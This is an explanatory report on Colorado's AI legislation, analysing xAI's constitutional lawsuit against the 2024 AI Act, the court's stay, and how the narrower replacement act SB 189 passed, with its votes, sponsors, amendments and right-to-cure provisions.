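xAI is a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX and has its headquarters in Palo Alto, California. It develops Grok, a general-purpose language model. It said the 2024 law applied to it because it had customers in Colorado and because businesses used Grok in consequential decisions. Weiser never filed an answer to the complaint, so no one has presented the state's defense in court. The best replies come from Supreme Court decisions and from a similar case that xAI brought in California.

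xAI's broadest claim was that the duty of reasonable care would force it to change Grok's answers. xAI argued that choosing training data and tuning a model are forms of expression, like designing a video game or selecting posts for a social-media feed. To guard against discrimination, it said, it would have to alter the data or the model. One published technique, for example, takes training data containing "he worked as an engineer" and adds "she worked as an engineer." xAI said the law also burdened its users, who have a right to receive information and would get "sanitized" answers.

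The company also accused Colorado of favoring one viewpoint. The 2024 law's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded efforts to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." If a court agreed that this was viewpoint discrimination, it would apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. The state would have to show that the law was the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling goal.

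The state could reply that the law regulated decisions about people and affected speech only incidentally. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without being a regulation of speech. Similarly, software that ranks a woman 600th out of 2,000 applicants conveys information, but the employer uses the ranking to reject her. A developer's duty also covered only "intended and contracted uses," so xAI could have reduced its risk by prohibiting customers from using Grok to rank applicants. Its consumer terms already prohibited high-stakes automated decisions about people, though its business terms did not expressly do so.

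This reply is stronger against a vendor of hiring software than against xAI, which sells one model for many purposes. Retraining Grok to rank applicants differently might also change its answers on unrelated subjects. xAI might have avoided some of these side effects by adjusting only the products it sold to employers and lenders.

xAI made a separate claim against the disclosure requirements, and this was probably its strongest. Courts are lenient when a state requires a business to disclose facts about what it sells, under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer*, on lawyers' advertising. The disclosures must be factual and uncontroversial. xAI argued that a statement about how it prevents algorithmic discrimination is neither, because researchers disagree about how to measure bias and the company would have to adopt Colorado's definition of it. It suggested that the state could test the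 models and publish the results itself. It also cited *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), in which a federal court in Colorado had dealt with forced disclosures about the risks of a product.

xAI had argued in Colorado that commercial speech, the kind to which *Zauderer* applies, includes only speech proposing a sale. Supporters of disclosure laws answered similar arguments in xAI's case over a California law that requires developers to reveal information about their training data. In an amicus brief, *XAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), they replied that commercial speech is broader and includes such disclosures. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, also defended such laws, arguing that developers control most of the information about how their systems work, according to its summary, Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

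In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the California law. According to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025), the judge found that xAI had not shown that the law would affect trade secrets, so the decision may offer little guidance on speech. Some of Colorado's requirements would also fit *Zauderer* better than others, since a summary of the types of training data is factual, while a list of foreseeable risks of discrimination requires judgment.

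### Interstate commerce and vagueness

The 2024 law protected Colorado residents even when they were outside the state. xAI gave the example of a health care company with no Colorado offices that uses Grok in a medical decision about a Coloradan who visits one of its clinics elsewhere. xAI could then be liable in Colorado for software it had built in California and sold to a company in another state. It argued that the Constitution bars one state from regulating business in the others.

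The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. xAI acknowledged that state laws may have effects elsewhere, but relied on a footnote in *Ross* about laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people "with no connection to the State." That phrase does not describe xAI well, since its complaint says it does business in Colorado and has many registered users there. A court troubled by the clinic example could bar Colorado from applying the law to such cases and otherwise leave it in force.

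xAI also argued that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighed its local benefits, which it called speculative because the legislature had made no findings that AI systems discriminate. It added that existing civil-rights laws already prohibited discriminatory outcomes. Elsewhere in the complaint, however, it described those laws as aimed at intentional discrimination, in order to show that the 2024 law went too far. The first description is more accurate for employment, where people can already sue over disparate impact. It also weakens xAI's case, because it means the 2024 law was less of a departure than the company claimed. Several justices in *Ross* also doubted that judges can weigh a company's costs against a benefit of a completely different kind.

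xAI claimed that the law was too vague for developers to tell what it required. For example, it asked whether one consumer's complaint would be a "credible report" of discrimination that it had to send to the attorney general, and how far back "historical discrimination" went. It said a spreadsheet listing applicants' law schools and grades might count as a "substantial factor" in hiring. The 2024 task force had failed to agree on what that term should mean.

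Still, courts tolerate more uncertainty in laws that carry civil penalties than in criminal laws, and judges have applied "reasonable care" in negligence cases for well over a century. A developer could also gain a presumption of reasonable care by following the law's specific requirements. Attorney General Weiser could have clarified the terms by rule but had not done so, and the law's duties were due to begin 12 weeks after xAI sued. The lack of rules made the vagueness claim more persuasive in April 2026.

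### Equal protection

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment limits a state's power to treat people differently because of race, sex and certain other traits. xAI said the exemption for increasing diversity gave the company an unconstitutional choice: keep Grok as it was and risk penalties for any disparate impact, or design a system to favor certain groups and escape liability.

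The exemption was narrower than that, because it applied only when a company offered or used a system for the "sole purpose" of expanding a pool or testing for discrimination. A general model like Grok would not qualify merely because xAI had adjusted it to favor some groups. An employer could use software to advertise a job to more women, for example, but the exemption did not clearly let the employer prefer women when choosing whom to hire. The phrase "participant pool" is less clear, since expanding a training program's participant pool might mean admitting people to the program. If a court found it unconstitutional to exempt such admissions, it could strike down the exemption without striking down the duty to prevent discrimination.

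The Justice Department joined the case only on the equal protection claim. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States a right to enter such cases when its attorney general certifies that they are important to the public. Weiser did not oppose the department's request to join. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called the intervention the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI.

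In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) objected to the diversity exemption and to the requirement that companies prevent unintentional disparate impact. Harmeet Dhillon, who led its Civil Rights Division, accused states like Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology." The department made a more careful argument in its complaint, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) quotes. It argued that a company using AI must monitor the results for different groups, will always find some disparities, and will adjust the system until they disappear because it fears liability. The department concluded that Colorado was pressuring companies to consider race and sex before any court had found discrimination.

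The Denver company's applicant-ranking software shows the flaw in this argument. If its vendor discovers that the software penalizes gaps in employment and that this hurts women, the vendor can stop counting gaps for everyone. The vendor has to compare men's and women's scores to find the problem, but it does not treat any applicant differently because of sex. Adding points to women's scores would treat applicants differently, and federal law has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex since 1991. The 2024 law also covered only "unlawful" disparities, and employment law lets an employer defend a practice that the job requires.

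The Justice Department's best response is that companies will not make such careful distinctions when the easiest way to avoid trouble is to equalize outcomes across groups. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under federal housing law but warned against applying the rule in ways that lead to racial quotas. If the department's broader theory succeeded, it would also threaten the parts of federal civil-rights law that hold employers responsible for unintentional disparities.

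### The stay

xAI and Weiser jointly asked the court on April 24 to pause the case and suspend enforcement, and they filed a revised request with the Justice Department the same day. Weiser's office promised not to write rules or enforce the 2024 law until the legislative session and any resulting rulemaking had ended, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

Accounts differ on which judge did what, but the docket is clear. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the Justice Department into the case on April 24 and referred the request for a pause to Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung. Chung granted it on April 27. His order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), has these main terms:

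- Weiser may not begin enforcement, or even an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues.
- This applies to the 2024 law and to any law replacing or amending it that the legislature enacted in the same session.
- xAI must request the injunction, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking" under the 2024 law or its replacement.
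- All other deadlines in the case wait until the court rules on the injunction.

The 14 days start only when the court rules, although some reports called the order a 14-day stay. If the court ruled on March 1, 2027, the attorney general could act on violations that occur from March 16 onward, but not on an employer's failure to send a notice in February, because the order's protection depends on when the violation happened.

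News outlets also disagreed about when the 28 days would start. HR Dive reported that they would run from the adoption of either new rules or new legislation. That reading would have given xAI until June 11, four weeks after Polis signed SB 189. Rocky Mountain Voice counted from the final rules, which fits the wording of the order better. xAI filed nothing by June 11, and the docket shows no sign that anyone objected.

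*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes the stay as a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that a judge normally grants only after considering whether the plaintiff is likely to win. But Chung did not assess xAI's claims. He applied a test for pausing litigation, based on cost, efficiency and the effect on other people. He found that a stay "does not negatively impact nonparties" but did not explain why. That finding is questionable, because rejected applicants and tenants would otherwise have gained enforceable rights to explanations and appeals on June 30.

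The agreement suited both sides because Weiser did not have to defend a law he wanted the legislature to change, and xAI stopped enforcement without having to prove its claims. The stay protects every developer and deployer, whereas the injunction xAI had requested would have protected only xAI.

### How much the lawsuit influenced SB 189

The lawsuit could not have prompted the main provisions of SB 189, because the working group drafted them before xAI sued. By March 17, the group had removed the three provisions xAI objected to most: the duty of reasonable care, the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the reports to the attorney general. It had also chosen January 1, 2027 as the start date. xAI described the draft in its complaint and noted that no legislator had introduced it.

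The lawsuit may have affected the timing. Rodriguez introduced SB 189 four days after the stay, following six weeks without a bill. But a Colorado bill needs at least three days to pass and the session was about to end, so he would have had to introduce it around then anyway. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* treats the two events as parallel developments.

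The lawsuit gave legislators a new reason to replace the 2024 law. If they didn't replace it, Colorado might eventually have to defend the broader law against the federal government, and xAI could use state officials' statements against the state in court. The complaint quoted Polis's signing letter as evidence that the law covered too much. A loss for Colorado could also have discouraged other states from passing similar laws.

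The stay, however, made the rewrite less urgent for businesses. Before April 27, they faced enforcement from June 30 if the legislature did nothing. The stay then protected them for months whether or not a bill passed. Companies that disliked SB 189 could have tried to block it and fought the 2024 law in court instead, though they would have had to comply with that law in full if they lost.

Rodriguez cited federal policy as a constraint on the rewrite. That policy included the executive order and the threat to Colorado's funding, which both predated the lawsuit by months, so his remark is not evidence that the lawsuit changed his mind. He had already spoken favorably of the draft in March, when he told Axios, "They kept the framework," as Rocky Mountain Voice later reported. Federal pressure probably made Democrats more willing to accept a narrower law, but the lawsuit came too late to determine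 the law's contents.

### Which law applied from June 30

Under a literal reading of SB 189, the 2024 law's duties began on June 30, 2026, and continue through December 31. The act's first section repeals the old provisions and substitutes the new ones, but under section 5 nearly all of that section takes effect on January 1, 2027. Nothing in the closing sections of the act, published by the Colorado General Assembly, moves the 2024 law's June 30 start date. Many summaries nonetheless say that SB 189 replaced the 2024 law before it took effect. Morrison Foerster (2026), for example, wrote that the older law "will not take effect."

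The legislature could have avoided this. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) rewrote the effective-date clause to put a few provisions into effect upon passage, but it did not immediately repeal the old duties or delay them further. Legislators may have assumed that the stay made a further delay unnecessary, or they may have overlooked the problem.

The state's lawyers also appear to treat the old text as current law, since the Colorado Department of Law relied partly on it when proposing rules in August. But legislators plainly did not want companies to build risk programs and write impact assessments for six months and then abandon them. A court might give weight to that purpose, but it would have to depart from a clear effective date. No court appears to have decided the question.

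Companies could ignore the old duties with little risk. For example, an employer that used ranking software in September 2026 without an impact assessment probably violated the 2024 law, but the stay prevents the attorney general from acting on violations from that period, and individuals could not sue under the law. Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce the law over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

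The protection comes mainly from the stay, because repeal alone would not end liability for a September violation. Under Colorado's general rule, people remain liable for penalties they incurred before a repeal unless the repealing act says otherwise, and the closing sections of SB 189 make no exception. The old duties could also matter indirectly, for instance if a contract required a software vendor to comply with all applicable laws.

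Section 5 brought the new subsection on adding parties to lawsuits into force in May, probably because of a numbering mistake. In the 2024 law, the subsection with the same number ruled out a private right of action. Someone could argue that the new subsection had replaced the old one and allowed private lawsuits during the second half of 2026. The argument would probably fail, because another subsection gave the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce the law.

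In July, after Polis had signed the replacement, a Trump administration proposal still mentioned the 2024 law's ban on algorithmic discrimination, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The article's subheading described Colorado's rules as "already repealed," although the repeal had apparently not yet taken legal effect.

### The case after May 14

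The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, last updated on November 16, shows only one development since Polis signed SB 189, a lawyer's withdrawal in October. xAI had not requested an injunction or amended its complaint. The rules were apparently still not final in early December, so xAI's 28 days had probably not begun.

The delay also affects SB 189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says the act will take effect on January 1 unless the lawsuit delays it. More precisely, companies will owe the new duties from January 1, but the stay will prevent the attorney general from enforcing them. If the department adopts its rules on December 31, xAI will have until January 28 to request an injunction. If the court then rules for the state on March 31, the attorney general can act only on violations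 from April 15 onward. By then Weiser's successor will be the defendant, because xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity.

xAI would need to rewrite much of its complaint to challenge SB 189. The new act has no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and no diversity exemption, so the equal-protection claims have almost nothing left to attack. The claim about compelled disclosures could survive in a weaker form, since developers must still describe their products' limitations and known risks to customers. Terms such as "materially influence" and "commercially reasonable" might support a new vagueness claim, depending on how clearly the final rules define them.

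xAI would also have to show that SB 189 applies to it. The consumer version of Grok may qualify for the act's exclusion for general chatbots. The business version probably does not, because xAI told the court that companies already used it in important decisions and that it was gaining customers in lending, insurance and housing. It could change its terms and marketing to exclude such uses, but it would risk losing those customers.

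## How did the bill pass both chambers in eight days?

Leaders of both parties sponsored SB 189, and nobody with the power to delay it tried to reopen the working group's agreement. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026) reported that the legislature finished work on the bill at 1:30 a.m. on May 12, 2026, the day before it had to adjourn. The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing* said the bill's trip through the Capitol took "a mere eight days," which matches the time from the first hearing on May 5 to the last Senate vote. The bill took eleven days from its introduction on May 1.

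The dates and votes below come from the Colorado General Assembly's history of the bill.

| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, May 1 | Introduction in the Senate | None |
| Tuesday, May 5 | Senate Business, Labor, & Technology Committee | 5-0 |
| Wednesday, May 6 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 7-0 |
| Wednesday, May 6 | Senate second reading | No count listed |
| Thursday, May 7 | Senate third reading; introduction in the House | 34-1 |
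| Friday, May 8 | House Judiciary Committee | 11-0 |
| Friday, May 8 | House Appropriations Committee | 10-1 |
| Friday, May 8 | House second reading | No count listed |
| Saturday, May 9 | House vote marked "PERM" | 50-13, two not voting |
| Saturday, May 9 | House third reading | 57-6, two not voting |
| Tuesday, May 12 | Senate accepts the House's changes | 34-1 |
| Tuesday, May 12 | Senate passes the bill again | 34-1 |
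| Thursday, May 14 | Governor Polis signs | None |

Colorado bars a chamber from holding a bill's second and third readings on the same day. SB 189 moved almost as fast as that rule allows, advancing every day from May 5 to May 9. Both chambers debated it at second reading under a "special order," which lets members take up a bill ahead of its normal place on the calendar. This let the House hold two committee votes and the floor debate on a single Friday.

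### Sponsors from both parties' leadership

A Colorado bill's prime sponsors are the members who present it and negotiate over it. All four prime sponsors of SB 189 were Democratic leaders: Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader; James Coleman, the Senate president; Monica Duran, the House majority leader; and Jennifer Bacon, the assistant House majority leader. The majority leaders schedule floor debate, so Rodriguez and Duran controlled when their bill would be debated in each chamber. In 2025, Rodriguez had that control only in the Senate.

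Another 41 members cosponsored the bill, 12 of them Republicans, going by the sponsor list on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy and the parties' committee assignments in January. The Republican senators were Minority Leader Cleave Simpson, Mark Baisley, Lisa Frizell, Barbara Kirkmeyer, Byron Pelton, Rod Pelton and Janice Rich. The Republican representatives were Minority Leader Jarvis Caldwell, Assistant Minority Leader Ty Winter, Ava Flanell, Ryan Gonzalez and Scott Slaugh. House Speaker Julie McCluskie, a Democrat, also cosponsored the bill, so its sponsors included the presiding officer, majority leader and minority leader of each chamber.

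SB 189's sponsors and cosponsors also included eight of the nine legislators who had led the four competing AI bills at the August 2025 special session. They included Titone, who had taken her name off the delay bill that session produced, and Baisley, who had wanted to repeal the 2024 law. Lindstedt, who had led a lighter bill that labor groups attacked, was now a senator and cosponsored SB 189 in the Senate. The only one of the nine who did not sponsor or cosponsor it was Ron Weinberg, a Republican who had proposed limiting the 2024 law to employment and public safety.

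### The Senate, May 5 to 7

The bill went first to the committee where Rodriguez had killed his own rewrite exactly a year before. No witness had supported that rewrite in May 2025. This time, 12 of the 23 witnesses supported SB 189, ten asked for amendments and none opposed it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The other witness, Berrick Abramson, who had facilitated the working group, was neutral. The committee's two Republicans, Marc Catlin and Larry Liston, voted yes with the three Democrats.

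The hearing ran from 2:06 p.m. to 3:32 p.m. The next morning the Appropriations Committee, which reviews what a bill will cost the state, adopted an amendment at 10:56 and sent the bill to the full Senate at 10:58, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) for that committee. The Senate debated the bill that day and approved two more amendments.

At third reading on May 7, Rodriguez told senators that the bill was "not everything I would have wished for" and that business and consumer groups could say the same. He presented it as a way to make innovation serve people. "We need to regulate AI and not have AI regulate us," he said, according to The Sum & Substance. Baisley, one of the legislature's most committed opponents of regulation, praised the bill because industry leaders "can live with this and can still work in Colorado."

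Rodriguez also argued that SB 189 would still do more than any other law in the country to tell consumers that AI was helping to make a decision. That is true only if "law" means an act of a legislature, because California's agency regulations require a fuller notice from the same date.

The bill's backers promised more than its text guaranteed. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a sponsor said that people who lose a job or an apartment because of automated technology "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision." But under SB 189, whether a rejected applicant learns those criteria depends on the attorney general's rules.

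The Senate passed the bill 34-1. Democrats held 23 of the 35 seats and Republicans 12, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Journal* (2026), so at least 11 Republicans voted yes. Neither The Sum & Substance nor The Colorado Sun named the senator who voted no or gave a reason for the vote. Rodriguez's 2024 bill had first passed the Senate 23-11.

### One Friday in the House

The bill reached the House on May 7, and the Judiciary Committee heard it the next morning. Bacon told members that the sponsors had started with three questions: who should be responsible when AI causes harm in an important decision, which decisions were important enough to regulate, and how the state could support the people affected. She said the sponsors had concluded from working through these questions that developers should explain their systems mainly to the businesses using them, not to the attorney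 general.

That changed the purpose of disclosure. Vendors would no longer have to report discrimination to the state, which would usually learn of a problem only through a complaint or its own investigation. Bacon's explanation makes sense for mistakes that a better-informed employer would avoid, but less sense for an applicant whose employer ignores a warning.

The committee amended the bill and approved it unanimously at 10:56 a.m., according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2026). Its chairman, Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, voted yes even though he thought the bill was far too weak. All four Republicans on the committee also supported it.

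The House Appropriations Committee voted about three hours later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2026) for that meeting shows that Scott Bottoms, a Republican, cast the only no vote and that Titone seconded the motion to send the bill to the floor. A year earlier, Titone had blocked an attempt to delay the 2024 law by talking until the deadline for second reading had passed.

The same tactic would have been much less effective in 2026. The 2025 proposal to delay the law reached second reading on the last night it could still pass. SB 189 reached second reading on May 8, and the House could have held that stage as late as May 12 and still taken a final vote on May 13. An opponent would have had to talk for days, and leaders could have limited the debate.

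### The 50-13 vote

Before the House passed the bill on Saturday, May 9, it held a separate vote that the official history labels only "PERM." This was almost certainly a vote on whether to let a member offer an amendment. Members normally amend bills at second reading but need the chamber's permission to do so at third reading. The House granted permission, 50-13, but then passed the bill without amendments.

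The member who asked for permission probably withdrew the amendment or never formally moved it. A recorded House vote rejecting it should appear between the other two votes on the Colorado General Assembly's list, but none does. The list does not identify the member or describe the amendment.

Forty of the 43 House Democrats, including both prime sponsors, Duran and Bacon, voted to let the House discuss the amendment to SB 189, but only ten of the 22 Republicans did. On April 28, the House had taken a similar vote on a bill about administrative burdens and refused permission, 20-43. Duran, Bacon's committee colleagues Carter and Clifford, and many other Democrats voted no that time, while much of the support came from Republicans, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2026). The change suggests that the amendment to SB 189 came from a Democrat, or at least that Democratic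 leaders did not mind letting the House discuss it.

Votes on whether to allow the amendment did not always match support for the bill. Republican cosponsors Caldwell, Flanell and Gonzalez did not vote for permission, and neither did Democratic cosponsors Andrew Boesenecker and Amy Paschal. Several Republicans who opposed the bill did vote for permission. Some of them had also supported permission in April, so they may think members should be free to offer amendments.

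The House did not amend the bill that day. A disputed change could have cost the bill some of its supporters, which was a greater danger than delay. The Judiciary Committee had already changed the bill on Friday, so the Senate would have to vote again anyway, and another amendment would have added little delay if the Senate accepted it.

### The final House debate

Mabrey, who voted for the bill, made the harshest criticism that reporters recorded on the House floor. He called AI systems "black boxes" that decide who gets hired, housed or admitted to college, and said that even the companies making and using them sometimes do not know how they work. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that he found it "incredibly alarming" that six months of work had produced a bill that did so little to protect people.

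Mabrey wanted consumers to be able to sue companies that violated the law. He also objected to how much the discussion had focused on keeping Colorado competitive, because he thought the AI industry was more interested in helping employers cut jobs than in creating them. Competitiveness had been one of Polis's main themes since 2024. But Mabrey decided that some regulation was better than none, and promised to bring the subject back in 2027.

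Bacon agreed that the legislature had more to discuss, particularly the privacy of the data that AI systems use, but she defended SB 189 as a modest improvement. "This is not a leap," she said. "But this is a hop. And it's in the right direction." Her description is fair compared with having no AI law in force, which was Colorado's situation that day. But the bill was a retreat from the 2024 law as written, which would have required companies to look for bias, and that was closer to Mabrey's point.

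### Who voted no in the House

The House passed the bill 57-6, with all 43 Democrats voting yes. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Journal* (2026) shows 22 Republicans in the minority caucus, and 14 of them also voted yes. Six of the other eight voted no, and two did not vote. Those eight were Bottoms, Mary Bradfield, Brandi Bradley, Max Brooks, Ken DeGraaf, Stephanie Luck, Larry Don Suckla and Weinberg.

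The two absent members were probably Bottoms and Bradfield. Both had excused absences from a vote on sports betting at 10:28 that morning, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2026). If they were still away, the six no votes came from Bradley, Brooks, DeGraaf, Luck, Suckla and Weinberg, and Bottoms, the only member to oppose SB 189 in a House committee, missed the final vote.

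News accounts of the debate did not report reasons from any of the six. Weinberg's vote would fit his record, since he had served on the 2024 task force and then proposed a much narrower law than SB 189. A reasonable guess is that the others opposed any AI mandate. Democrats could have passed the bill in either chamber without Republican votes, so the opponents had little reason to campaign against it.

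Republican support also protected Democratic moderates from the charge that they had voted to drive technology companies out of Colorado, and it made a later repeal less likely if control of the legislature changed. Many Republicans also had a practical reason to vote yes, because defeating SB 189 would have left in place the 2024 law, which imposed heavier duties.

### Why the Senate voted again

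The House Judiciary Committee amended the bill after the Senate passed it on May 7, so it had to go back to the Senate. Early on May 12, senators voted 34-1 to accept the House's changes, then 34-1 to repass the amended bill. It went to Polis that day.

If the Senate had refused the changes, the two chambers would have had less than two days to negotiate and pass a common text. The session ended on May 13, its 120th day, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Legislature ends session while passing new laws on police cameras, abortion meds* (2026). Legislators had left themselves even less time in 2024, when the Senate accepted the House's changes a few hours before adjournment.

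"Everybody lost and everybody won," Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun after the vote. The newspaper noted that the two-year dispute ended with little fanfare.

### Why so few members pressed for changes

Supporters repeatedly reminded legislators how hard the agreement had been to reach. At the first Senate hearing, witnesses stressed that an unusual mix of interests had spent six months and hundreds of hours on it, according to Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026). The Colorado House Democrats (2026) published a sponsor's statement that the group had "laid the groundwork" for the bill. On the Senate floor, Rodriguez emphasized that the parties had accepted the final draft, according to Citizen Portal's *Colorado Senate adopts first-in-the-nation framework for automated decision'making* (2026). That summary is AI-written and misspells Baisley's name,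 so it may be only roughly accurate.

Changing even an unwise provision could have lost the bill support that had taken hundreds of hours to negotiate. If a Democrat had added a right for rejected applicants to sue over a missing notice, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, whose president particularly valued the ban on such lawsuits, might have turned against the bill, and Polis might have vetoed it. If a Republican had exempted small employers, labor and civil-rights groups might have withdrawn their support. A legislator who wanted either change had to decide whether it was worth risking the rest of the bill.

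Members adopted six amendments, five in the Senate and one in the House. The three from the Senate committees passed without objection. Sponsors turned down more divisive requests, including one from the Colorado AFL-CIO and others to remove the right to cure. Dennis Dougherty, the federation's executive director, told the House Judiciary Committee that the bill "may be the best we can do right now," but warned other states not to copy it.

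Mabrey's conduct is the best evidence of this restraint. With five days left in the session, he had serious objections to the bill and chaired a committee that had to approve it. He could have tried to use that position to demand a right to sue, but he voted to advance the bill and saved his objections for a speech.

Leadership and the calendar also sped the bill along. Legislatures pass many bills in their final week, and a bill that majority leaders sponsor does not have to wait for floor time. The 2024 law's June 30 start date gave members another reason to finish, although the stay had already removed the immediate threat of enforcement. These factors can explain the bill's speed but not why only seven legislators voted against it, since the same majority leader had failed to pass a rewrite in May 2025 with a similar deadline approaching.

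### What the public had time to see

The working group's draft had been public for more than six weeks when Rodriguez introduced SB 189 on Friday, May 1. The legislature held its first hearing on the bill on Tuesday afternoon, May 5, so anyone who wanted to testify had four days, including a weekend, to work out how the bill differed from the draft and prepare.

The Senate committee heard and questioned 23 witnesses in about 70 minutes, an average of three minutes each. It also accepted written statements. Legislative staff published their first estimate of the bill's cost on May 4 and revised it on May 6, the day the full Senate debated the bill. The House amended the bill on a Friday morning and passed it on Saturday, leaving the public about a day to read the new text and contact their representatives.

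After a Senate committee rewrote the clause on effective dates, legislators did not correct its apparent numbering mistake or its failure to postpone the 2024 law's duties at any later stage. Haste is a likely explanation, though legislators also miss such errors in bills that move slowly.

Apart from the vote on permission, every recorded count in the official history is on advancing or passing the whole bill. The near-unanimous votes therefore show that 91 legislators preferred SB 189 to the alternative, but not how many would have supported allowing private lawsuits or requiring companies to test their software for bias. The working group had settled those questions in private, and neither came to a recorded vote.

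### The signing

Polis had 30 days to act on the bills the legislature sent him at the end of the session. He signed SB 189 on May 14, the day after adjournment, with all four prime sponsors beside him. CBS News reported that it was the first bill he signed after the session. He had signed the 2024 law with a letter of objections.

Rodriguez used the occasion to call the 2024 law "pretty aggressive." He said he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead" of his time and had never meant to hurt AI, which he considered a great tool. The same day, Polis signed a law requiring state agencies to review their rules every five years, and said he wanted the minimum regulation that would achieve the best outcome.

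Coleman explained his support by describing his own job search. He applied for a job under the name Rashad and heard nothing. Two weeks later he applied for the same job under the name James and got it. He said that neither people nor technology should discriminate in this way, directly or indirectly. Coleman could suspect discrimination because he could compare two applications, but an applicant who receives a notice under SB 189 will usually have only her own rejection to go by.

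## Which changes were sought, and which were accepted?

Legislators adopted six amendments to SB 189 in May 2026, none of which changed what a company must tell a rejected applicant. They refused nearly every larger change that witnesses requested. Rodriguez had already made the most important change to the working group's draft, a shorter, temporary right to cure, before the bill's first hearing.

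### From the March draft to the May bill

The Colorado General Assembly's text of the introduced bill differs from the Colorado AI Policy Working Group's March draft in the right to cure and in several smaller ways, some of which affect people's rights. Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) calls the bill "virtually identical" to the draft apart from the right to cure, which is a fair description of its structure.

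| Subject | March draft | Bill as introduced | Signed act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fix a violation | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| End of the right to cure | None | January 1, 2030 | January 1, 2030 |
| First notice to consumers | When the company uses the software | Before it uses the software | Before it uses the software |
| Right to correct data | After any consequential decision using covered software | Only after an adverse outcome | Only after an adverse outcome |
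| Human review, where commercially reasonable | A person may request it | The company must provide it on request | The company must provide it on request |
| Details of software and data | What the company reasonably knows or the developer provides | What the developer provides | What the developer provides |
| Effective date | January 1, 2027 | None for the act as a whole | January 1, 2027, with a few parts earlier |

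The change to the human review provision helped consumers. The draft let a rejected applicant ask for a review but did not expressly require the company to provide one. The bill also required the attorney general to write rules on reviews and corrections, a requirement missing from the draft's section on those rights.

Other changes helped companies. Suppose an employee wins a promotion but learns that the software used an incorrect performance record. Under the draft, she could have asked her employer to correct the record before the next promotion decision. SB 189 gives her no right to a correction until a decision goes against her.

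The change to what must be disclosed about software and data could matter more. An employer might add a background-check company's records to software bought from another company. The employer would know where those records came from, so the draft would have required it to name the source to a rejected applicant who asked. The literal text of SB 189 requires the employer to name only the sources it learned about from the software's developer. The attorney general's rules may require it to name the others too.

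The drafters also moved a limit on facial recognition, perhaps by accident. Both the draft and the bill exclude fraud prevention from consequential decisions. In the draft, facial recognition qualified for that exclusion only if its sole purpose was to confirm a person's claimed identity. The bill split the exclusion into separate parts and attached the limit only to compliance with economic sanctions. A bank that compares a loan applicant's face with photographs of suspected fraudsters may therefore fall outside the act, although the draft would probably have covered it.

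### The right to cure

The right to cure was already in the draft, where section 6-1-1706(3) gave companies 90 days to fix a violation. Mayer Brown (2026) and Covington both described the provision in March. Rodriguez cut the period to 60 days and added the 2030 expiry. He told the Senate committee that the longer right in the draft was like a "get-out-of-jail-free card," Colorado Newsline reported.

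He also changed which companies get time to cure a violation. The draft guaranteed it to every company that had not broken the law knowingly or repeatedly. Under the Colorado General Assembly's signed text, the attorney general offers it only "if a cure is deemed possible." For example, if an employer refused to review a rejection and has since filled the job, the attorney general could decide that the violation cannot be cured and sue immediately.

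The new clause may be gentler on companies in one respect, however. Under the draft, the attorney general could still ask a court to prevent future violations after a company had fixed one. SB 189 omits that provision and lets the attorney general sue if the company fails to fix the violation, which implies that a company that does fix it cannot be sued at all. The wording closely follows Colorado's general privacy law, which also gave companies a temporary right to fix violations within 60 days. That right expired at the start of 2025.

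Suppose the Denver company misses the March 31 deadline for sending explanations to its 1,950 rejected applicants, and the attorney general notifies it of the violation on June 1. SB 189 gives the company until July 31 to send them, while the draft would have given it until August 30. If it meets the July deadline, it pays no penalty, and the applicants learn about the software's role up to four months late.

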